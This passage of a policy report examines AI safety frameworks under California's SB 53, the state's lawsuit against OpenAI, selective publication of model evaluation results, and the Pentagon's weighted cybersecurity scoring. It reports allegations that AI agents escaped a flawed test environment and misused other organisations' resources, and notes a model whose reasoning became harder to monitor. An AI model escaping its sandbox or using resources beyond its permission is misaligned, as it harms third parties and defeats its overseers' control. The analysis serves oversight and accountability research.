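OpenAI seems to agree. In August it asked California to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity rules throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for such monitoring. He also said the rules might be necessary anyway. OpenAI can write the same duty into its own framework without waiting for lawmakers,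 and SB 53 would then make it binding on OpenAI alone.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public-nuisance provision, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both laws are older than SB 53, which the caption does not cite.

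These laws suit the facts better than SB 53 does. The state doesn't have to show that the attack met SB 53's reporting threshold, and it can argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading wherever the company made them. The state might also be able to use a breach of SB 53 as the basis for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful practices.

Bonta makes several allegations:

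- OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- It assured the public that it had strict control over such tests, which was misleading.
- It "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

The last allegation is the closest to the Midas Project's complaints, but it isn't the same. An internal policy may be unpublished, such as a rule on how to configure a sandbox. Even if Bonta proves that staff broke such a rule, he won't necessarily have proved that OpenAI violated its framework. A court could also find that OpenAI misled the public without finding that it broke any policy.

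The complaint also says the state has struggled to learn what OpenAI left out. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in September. The office says that it received blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents and had publicly disclosed 27 of them. The EU has also demanded information from OpenAI, and it can fine companies that fail to answer.

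OpenAI disputes Bonta's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own controls.

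The state based its allegations "on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims it has yet to prove. It wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants. At that rate, one defendant would need to commit 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. The court order would therefore probably matter more than the fines, since it could require OpenAI to contain and monitor its tests whether or not its framework covers them.

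### Internal work that OpenAI paused

OpenAI has also taken steps that its framework may not have required. In August it announced that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber risk, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. That month it also said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said that improving security for training and testing its models had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

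The pause is some evidence that OpenAI takes the danger seriously, and it affected internal work, where the attack on Hugging Face began. Judging the company only by its missing tiers would underestimate what it does. If OpenAI has a rule for when to pause internal work, it could add that rule to the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

However, OpenAI paused only some of the work on Astra and released the model in September. The pause was OpenAI's own decision, made after an embarrassing attack and in the same month that Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation. A company facing less scrutiny, or more pressure from a competitor, might decide differently.

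### How much detail a framework needs

California now has to decide how detailed these frameworks should be. Ziosi and colleagues say this is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They defend the basic design of SB 53, in which companies devise their own methods and disclose the evidence while public bodies verify their claims. They argue that governments know too little about a fast-moving technology and that a premature rule could lock in a bad policy. One contributor has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting either company.

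Detailed frameworks are risky under this law because a company can break each precise promise it makes. A framework that specified every test would also go out of date within months. But the disputes over OpenAI's frameworks were not about technical detail. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex with one sentence saying that its safeguards applied only when high cyber risk and long-range autonomy occurred together. In two more sentences, it could have said whether it would publish tiers and listed the kinds of internal testing that the framework covers.

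California could therefore require companies to state precisely when each commitment applies and what they will publish, while leaving them to choose their tests and safeguards. This wouldn't stop a company from promising too little, but it would make the omissions visible. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration wants to go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, so that they can no longer lower their obligations by writing a weaker framework. It also recommends mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has not yet enacted these recommendations.

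Even if the text were clearer, someone would still need to check whether the company follows it. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Newsom has signed two laws that could help. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

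The value of these auditors will depend on what information they can access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. For OpenAI, that information would include the monitoring logs from the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, which auditors could use to check whether anyone was watching the test environment.

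## Publishing only part of an evaluation suite

Most public evidence about how dangerous an AI model is comes from tests that its developer chose, ran and wrote up. A model's evaluation suite is the full set of tests that its developer runs or is due to run on it, and developers often publish only some of the results. The European Commission lists the companies that signed its code of practice, but nobody keeps a list of the tests in each suite, so a reader of a model card can't tell whether 15 clean results came from a suite of 15 tests or one of 20.

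Some omissions are harmless, such as when a company drops a test because it was faulty or repeated another one. But selective reporting, where a company decides what to publish after seeing the results, can make a model look much safer than the full suite would, even if nobody lies.

Companies have strong reasons to prefer results that show no dangerous capabilities. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a model had crossed certain thresholds, Anthropic might have had to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but outsiders can't confirm that from the published results alone.

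### How results go missing

Sometimes a result is missing because the company never ran the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic concentrated on biological risks when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no evaluations for chemical risk. Readers can allow for that gap because it is on record, but they can't do the same for Grok 4, which had no model card. According to Fortune (2025), xAI claimed that it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

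Developers publish other results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no model card. Delays matter most for models with open weights, which anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies if a report reveals a danger. Meta's Llama 4 has open weights, and Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that Meta had not released a technical report for it. Meta's score in the institute's transparency index fell from 60 to 31.

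A company may also publish results for a different version of the model than the one it released. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, so Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model. She may be wrong, but such a large jump in performance was a good reason to publish new results whichever model Deep Think used.

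Testing the right version of a model can still mislead if the company tests it only with its safeguards on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that such results make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

Stopping a test early is probably the hardest omission to spot. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts. A company that stops after 50 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no failures (0.99^50). After 300 attempts, the chance is only 5%. Readers can allow for a small test if the model card includes how many attempts the company made and how many it had planned, but not if it gives only a percentage.

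### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site's operators convert the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time, ignoring ties.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected 5,800 contests from early 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They found 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had ten and Amazon seven, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Meta had 16 more on a separate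 leaderboard for models that handle images. Companies didn't have to publish these variants' scores, so they could test many and publish only the best.

Singh and colleagues then tried it themselves by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

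The gap between the identical copies could easily be due to chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the scores of two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company that can submit many variants and hide most of the scores can benefit from these chance differences.

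The size of the advantage depends on the number of variants. If n equally good variants have scores that follow a bell curve, the best of them will on average beat their mean by E(n) standard deviations:

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the share of the curve below x.

| Variants tested | Average lead of the best one, in standard deviations | Lead in points, if one standard deviation is 11 |
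|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A company that tests 27 equally good variants can expect its best score to be about two standard deviations too high. The first few extra variants raise the expected best score the most, so a limit on private testing would have to be quite low to make much difference. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit such as three variants at a time.

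The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* produced larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. LMArena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The boost shrinks towards zero as new users vote, because their votes played no part in choosing the winning variant.

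LMArena also argues that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is partly right, because variants differ in quality. If the real differences between them have the same standard deviation as the chance errors, about half of the winner's lead is real and the rest is luck. Users benefit from the real half if the company releases the winning variant.

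After users complained, Meta acknowledged that the version of Llama 4 it had entered on a leaderboard was optimised for that leaderboard, The Decoder reported. The unoptimised model, Maverick, did much worse when Meta submitted it.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few preferred companies knew they could test privately, and they found no private variants from academic labs. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows. It says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that Cohere's private variants on the main leaderboard were part of their experiment.

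Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. LMArena instead promised to mark a score "provisional" until 2,000 people had voted after the release, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. This would reduce the effect of luck, but readers still wouldn't see the scores of the variants that did worse.

On a safety test, a company would want the lowest score instead of the highest. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Suppose a model's true rate is 52%, and each run's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. One run would fall below 50% about 16% of the time, but the lowest of ten runs would fall below 50% about 82% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. She doesn't accuse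 xAI of choosing among runs, but a score that close to a threshold means much more if readers know how many runs there were.

A company may publish a bad score and still not act on it. A week after setting its threshold, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Because the score was public, outsiders could use it to challenge that decision.

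### Finding danger among 20 tests

Suppose a suite has 20 tests, three of which show danger. The company publishes 15 results, all clean, so the three dangerous results are among the five it left out. If it had chosen those five at random, they would include all three dangerous results only 0.9% of the time, because only ten of the 1,140 possible sets of three tests fall entirely within the missing five.

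A regulator would see 15 clean results and have to decide which tests to re-run, without knowing at first that any test had shown danger. If it picked two of all 20 tests at random, it would have a 28% chance of including at least one that showed danger. If it picked two of the five missing tests, the chance would be 90%, because only one of the ten possible pairs contains no such test. A regulator that didn't know which tests were missing would have to re-run 11 of the 20 to reach 90%.

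That saving would matter a great deal to the EU's AI Office, which can run its own tests but has few staff. Its success rate would be lower in practice, since testers often need skill and time to get a model to show what it can do. If each re-run of a dangerous test revealed the danger only 70% of the time, the Office's chance of finding something would fall to 69% if it re-ran two of the missing tests and 20% if it chose two from all 20, so focusing on the missing tests would still make it more than three times as likely to succeed.

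To check whether a company has published all its test results, a regulator needs the full list of tests, and the company has to fix that list before it sees any results. Otherwise, a company that ran 20 tests could leave five off the list and report that it had published 15 out of 15.

The 0.9% figure shows that the omission was almost certainly not random, but it doesn't prove that the company was hiding something. The details of tests that reveal danger are also the most likely to help an attacker. A company that withheld results only for security reasons might therefore leave out the same five tests as one that wanted to look safe. The regulator would have to examine the withheld results to find out whether the security reason was genuine.

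### How medicine gets the list in advance

Researchers who test a new drug face the same temptation. They may measure a dozen or more outcomes, such as deaths, pain and side effects, and could publish only the ones that favour the drug. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years and exposed many patients to heart risks.

Many countries, including the US, therefore require researchers to register clinical trials. Before a trial begins, researchers list every outcome they plan to measure in a public register, which records the date, and mark the most important as primary and the rest as secondary. Anyone can later compare the published article with the register and see which outcomes are missing.

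Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked reported outcomes against planned ones for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked first for a detailed plan dated before the trial began, and used the trial register if they couldn't find one. If the researchers had openly declared a change, Goldacre and colleagues counted the outcome as correctly reported. At least two people checked each trial, and a senior clinical academic then repeated the work.

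The 67 trials had 97 planned primary outcomes, of which 19 did not appear anywhere in the published articles. Another four appeared but not as primary outcomes. Of 818 planned secondary outcomes, 367 were missing. The articles also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers had added without saying so, and they declared only about one in seven of their additions. In all, 58 of the 67 trials had undeclared discrepancies. (An earlier tally from the same project, quoted in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, was 354 unreported outcomes and 357 silent additions.)

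Researchers left out 20% of the primary outcomes and 45% of the secondary ones, which they had rated as less important. An AI regulator could approximate risk-weighted coverage in the same way, by asking companies to mark their most important tests before they see the results.

Registration made it possible to count these omissions but didn't prevent them. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal* argued that interested readers could compare the documents. Goldacre and colleagues found that this took one to seven hours per trial, which is longer than most readers would spend. *JAMA* suggested that the people who run a register should deal with its errors.

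Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* complained that register entries were often vague, wrong or out of date. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, two in registers and one in the trial's own plan.

The *Annals* editors made a fairer point that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. Researchers do learn things during a trial, but the reporting rules that the journals were listed as endorsing already let them change an outcome if they say so and explain why. The editors also saw no need for corrections when a trial's main conclusions held up. Goldacre and colleagues accept that many discrepancies won't change a trial's conclusion, but argue that tolerating them makes it easier to mislead readers when it matters. In the earlier studies that looked at this, switched outcomes favoured statistically significant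 results in about half of the trials.

AI researchers don't have a comparable system. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the venues where they publish do not require them to register experiments, and recommends that venues start requiring it. It acknowledges that researchers in other fields report more stress and longer projects with registration, although they still favour it.

An AI model changes every few days during development, so it would make little sense for a register of safety tests to include every informal check an engineer runs. A company could instead register the tests it will run on the version it intends to release, the number of attempts for each test, and the score that would count as dangerous. It could add or replace tests later, with a date and a reason. The regulator would then need to assign someone to compare the register with the model card, a kind of check that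 medicine left largely to volunteers.

### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

Several groups have proposed standard formats for reporting AI tests. *EvalCards* (2025) explains that ordinary model cards aren't enough because the usual template has no dedicated section for safety evaluations. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes recording the context of a test, such as who the auditors were, what access they had and who reviewed their work.

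STREAM, a more detailed standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with feedback from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the model version and how human experts scored on the same test. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and none otherwise.

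Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the gaps don't show that they ignored it.

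A missing detail can change how a test result should be read. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, however, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

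OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of that virology test in which only one answer was correct. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a real difference that the easier version had concealed. OpenAI may have chosen the easier version in good faith, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report.

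STREAM is much less useful for finding tests that a company left out, because most of its criteria apply to the tests a report contains. In the earlier example, the company could earn full marks on each of its 15 published tests despite leaving out the other five.

| How the result goes missing | What STREAM requires | Would readers notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The company never ran the test | No list of tests left out | No |
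| It ran the test but did not publish it | No list of tests left out | No |
| It tested another version | The exact version tested | Yes, if they know which version it released |
| It stopped early | The number of questions and runs | Only if they know how many it had planned |
| It published late | The time allowed for interpreting results before release | No, since this is not the publication date |

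STREAM addresses some choices a company could make after seeing its results. To earn full credit, a report has to give the scores that would indicate danger and state whether the company set them before or after the test. Another criterion covers whether the company registered in advance what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. Adding a criterion for a dated list of all planned tests would be a small change to the standard and would close its largest gap.

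*Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers the reporting of language-model evaluations in general, not just chemical and biological tests. It measures how completely developers and others document their results, but it relies on published results that reach a shared database, so it misses any test that a company keeps private. *Evaluation Cards* also warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high score for completeness as evidence that their tests were good, even though a company can document a weak test perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues likewise say that nobody should use STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

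### A public taxonomy of evaluation choices

A list of tests leaves out the judgements behind the results. In November 2026 Martino Lena proposed that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of these judgements, organised by stage of a model's life cycle. Companies would place each decision in the taxonomy and explain the principles behind it. They could still decide as they liked, but the AI Office could compare their choices and ask why one company kept differing from the rest.

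One of her examples is how OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra, the model whose system card had no risk tiers. When Astra refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. A model that completed 40 of 100 dangerous tasks and refused 30 would score 70% under OpenAI's method, but 40% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's method is the more cautious one, and the company disclosed it. But a reader who compared Astra's score with that of a model scored the other way could misjudge which was more dangerous.

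Another example is the decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but they couldn't determine how much loss of monitorability was acceptable.

The taxonomy would be most useful if it covered decisions about which tests to run, when to stop them and which results to publish. A company could still give a bland reason, such as lack of time, but if four of its competitors had found time for the same test, the AI Office would have good reason to press for a better answer. Martino Lena notes that the AI Office could start without waiting for companies, because all of her examples come from public documents.

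### When to keep results confidential

Companies shouldn't publish every part of an evaluation suite. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain steps that would help a person do it. Even a bare score might draw an attacker's attention to a model that is good at the task. Publishing the questions can also spoil a test, because they may end up in the training data of later models.

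These arguments are stronger for some parts of a result than for others. A test's name and number of questions usually reveal very little, while a full answer may reveal a great deal. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies publish one sample question with the sensitive parts blacked out. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but gave no example. Reed and colleagues could not tell from the description whether the questions required planning or only recalling facts.

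When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company share them confidentially with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. A company that does this loses no points under STREAM.

The same method could work for whole tests. In the example with 20 tests, the company would file its list with the regulator before testing and all 20 results afterwards. It would publish the 15 that were safe to release. The regulator would confirm publicly that it had received the other five and say whether any had crossed the danger score the company had registered. Readers would know that the published results were incomplete, without learning how to build anything dangerous.

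The public would have to trust the regulator's judgement, and the regulator would need staff who understood the tests. It would also need a legal right to the results, because companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access to it, according to Martino Lena. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but under a filing requirement it would not have decided whether or when to give access.

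## US defence contractors and a weighted security score

Companies that hold sensitive information for the US Department of Defense work from a fixed list of 110 security requirements. The department has given almost every requirement a point value, so a contractor's score depends on which ones it misses as well as how many. The score is an official measure of coverage weighted by risk, and AI has nothing quite like it.

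### From promises to scores

The list, NIST SP 800-171, sets 110 requirements for protecting sensitive government information that is not secret, such as technical drawings of a weapon part. The requirements range from limiting who can log in to escorting visitors. Since 2016, the Pentagon has required contractors with this kind of information to apply all 110, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

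At first the Pentagon relied mostly on contractors' word. Bidders declared that they would meet the requirements, and a company that hadn't finished could write a plan for when and how it would. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors weren't applying the requirements consistently. The Pentagon responded in 2020 by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking whether they do. After complaints about cost and complexity, it simplified the programme to three levels:

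| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses, under the full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical unclassified information | 110 plus 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

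At Level 2, contractors with defence-related information need the outside firm.

### How the score works

In its *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology*, DoD (2020) starts every contractor at 110 and subtracts points for each requirement it hasn't met:

- 5 points if the gap could let an attacker exploit the network significantly or steal sensitive data. An example is failing to limit access to authorised users.
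- 3 points if the effect is specific and confined, as when a company doesn't encrypt sensitive data on mobile devices.
- 1 point if the effect is limited or indirect, such as reassigning an old username too soon.

If a contractor misses a requirements worth 5 points, b worth 3 and c worth 1, its score is:

S = 110 − 5a − 3b − c

Forty-four requirements are worth up to 5 points, 14 are worth 3 and 51 are worth 1. The remaining requirement is a system security plan, which describes the contractor's systems and how it protects them. It has no point value because assessors work from the plan and can't produce a score without it. A contractor that had a plan but met none of the other requirements would lose 313 points and score −203.

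With two exceptions, a company gets no credit for partly meeting a requirement, even if it has finished 75% of a rollout. A company that partly implements multi-factor authentication (logging in with a second proof of identity, such as a code) or encryption loses 3 points instead of 5.

Suppose two contractors each miss ten requirements, so both have 91% coverage. The first misses ten requirements worth 1 point each, including locking idle screens and synchronising clocks, and scores 100. The second misses ten worth 5 points each, including malware protection and audit logs, and scores 60.

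The Pentagon starts the score at 110 and subtracts up to 313 points, so the score isn't a percentage. The first contractor's risk-weighted coverage is 303/313, or 97%, and the second's is 263/313, or 84%. The Pentagon's version makes the difference look much larger, which is useful for getting a manager's attention.

A total also doesn't show which requirements are unmet. Under the 2020 method, the contractor posts its total in a Pentagon database but not the result for each requirement. An official who sees only a score of 95 can't tell whether the contractor has fifteen minor gaps or three serious ones.

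### Requirements that may not be postponed

A contractor has to meet every requirement to hold full Level 2 status, so the Pentagon accepts partial adoption only temporarily. The weights help determine which gaps a contractor can fix later. According to the Federal Register, a contractor with a few gaps can get conditional status and win contracts with it.

*Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* requires the contractor to score at least 88 out of 110, or 80%. The Net Effect's *Understanding POAMs in CMMC 2.0*, a vendor's summary of the rule, lists the other limits. The contractor may postpone only requirements worth 1 point, plus the encryption requirement if it already encrypts its data with a product the government has not validated. It may not postpone any of the 15 basic requirements from Level 1.

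Five of the requirements worth 1 point are on that basic list, including controlling connections to outside systems, keeping sensitive information off public websites and escorting visitors. A contractor may postpone the other 46, plus encryption in the one case.

Here is how the rules treat five contractors, assuming that the ones missing ten or twenty-two 1-point requirements miss only requirements they may postpone:

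| Requirements missed | Coverage | Score | Conditional status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worth 5 points | 99% | 105 | No |
| Ten worth 1 point | 91% | 100 | Yes |
| Twenty-two worth 1 point | 80% | 88 | Yes |
| Ten worth 5 points | 91% | 60 | No |
| Fifty worth 1 point | 55% | 60 | No |

The contractor with the highest score in the table can't get conditional status, while one that misses 22 requirements can. The list of requirements that may be met later therefore matters more than the minimum score. A contractor can't make up for missing malware protection by doing well on everything else, whereas an AI company can make up for a missing safeguard in a scorecard that averages dozens of criteria.

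Conditional status lasts at most 180 days. Within that time, a contractor that used an outside assessor must fix the gaps and pass a second assessment, and the assessor must post the results, according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulation. A fixed deadline also solves a problem with AI companies' promises, which is that a late requirement can look the same as an abandoned one for years.

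A perfect score doesn't guarantee that every safeguard is in place. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a requirement counts as met if it doesn't apply, or if the contractor's security plan describes a lasting exception, such as a laboratory machine that can't run the required software. An alternative measure earns credit only if the Pentagon's chief information officer has already judged it equally effective. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, the company writes its own reasons for excluding a control and an auditor reviews them.

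### The suspension of outside assessment

CMMC began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, starting with self-assessments. A second phase, with outside certification, was due to start a year later, but the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended it on 13 July 2026. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens", especially for small companies. According to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, the third and fourth phases are also on hold, and contracting officials may now ask only for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2.

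The 110 requirements still apply, and the Pentagon will carry out some assessments itself, but the suspension leaves most contractors with self-assessed scores, which the Pentagon's 2020 method rates as "Low" confidence. A document review by trained Pentagon staff raises the rating to "Medium", and only a thorough check of the evidence, such as a demonstration of multi-factor authentication, raises it to "High".

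Self-assessment also gives the Pentagon less information. Outside assessors have to submit a result for every part of every requirement, and a self-assessed total leaves out that detail.

In August, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that self-assessed scores had reached a record high while contractors questioned their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described a similar pattern in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both firms sell security products or services to contractors, so they benefit from worry about the scores, but the result is what one would expect when companies grade themselves and contracts depend on the grade.

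The Pentagon's concern about cost is serious, though. The Small Business Administration estimates that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The Pentagon had earlier estimated that the assessments alone would cost between $4,042 and $117,768. There may also be too few assessors for the more than 100,000 contractors that would eventually need an assessment. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for such a shortage.

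Suspending the assessments may not save most of the money. The Pentagon asked the industry for comments, and internal summaries covered 997 responses. According to *CMMC Pause*, the security vendor Hive Systems' account of reporting by Federal News Network, respondents often cited the cost of software licences, specialised systems and documentation. Contractors need much of this to meet the 110 requirements, whether or not an outside assessor checks them. Some respondents also cited the cost of outside assessment.

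By the end of October, a Pentagon task force had outlined options that included clearer guidance for assessors, different deadlines for fixing gaps and a narrower restart of outside certification. The Pentagon had not approved any of them or set a new date.

### MORSECORP and the False Claims Act

A contractor that inflates its score can still face a lawsuit. The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment, and lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. In March 2025, MORSECORP, a contractor to the Army and Air Force, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a suit under the Act.

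MORSE had assessed itself and posted its score in the Pentagon's database. An outside assessor then gave it a lower score, and the government alleged that MORSE failed to update the posted score promptly. The settlement was the first under the Act based on such a failure, according to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025).

Kevin Berich, MORSE's head of security, sued the company and its chief executive, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. SecurityWeek reported that he alleged MORSE had inflated its score, had not fully implemented the required controls and used email services that fell short of the government's security rules. He also alleged that it had no consolidated system security plan, the document from which assessors derive the score.

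Whistleblowers file these complaints under seal, and the government investigates before it decides whether to join. Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the firm that represented Berich, says the government gave notice on 17 March 2025 that it would join the case to settle it. The settlement covered claims for payment from January 2018 to February 2023. Berich received 18.5% of the settlement, or $851,000, according to Alston & Bird.

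MORSE's old score stayed on record after an outside assessment produced a new one. The government learned of the difference only when someone who knew both scores reported it. CMMC would close this gap by having assessors post their results directly, but only for contractors that have an outside assessment.

A company can lower its legal risk under SB 53, California's AI law, by promising less, but a defence contractor can't shorten its list of 110 requirements. Its main choice is whether to report its gaps honestly. It may lose a contract if it reports a low score, and failing to meet the requirements can itself breach the contract, but reporting a false score adds the risk of a fraud case.

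The Act gives whistleblowers a reason to come forward by paying them 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The same 18.5% share of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be $185,000, which may not be enough to persuade a well-paid AI engineer to risk their career. An effective reward for reporting omissions therefore requires large penalties as well as a generous share.

The Act works too slowly and is used too rarely to replace routine checks. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the MORSE case as the ninth cyber settlement since the Justice Department began the initiative in 2021, and the third focused on these NIST controls. By comparison, the Pentagon has about 200,000 suppliers. The Act also protects government money, so it would apply to an AI developer that lied to win a federal contract but not to one that misled only the public.

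### Who set the weights and on what evidence

NIST does not rank the 110 requirements. The Pentagon assigned the points according to how much damage a missing requirement could do to a contractor's network and the sensitive data on it. It explains its reasoning for each category and gives examples, but cites no breach data. The weights are expert judgement, as are those in Stelling and colleagues' study of AI safety frameworks.

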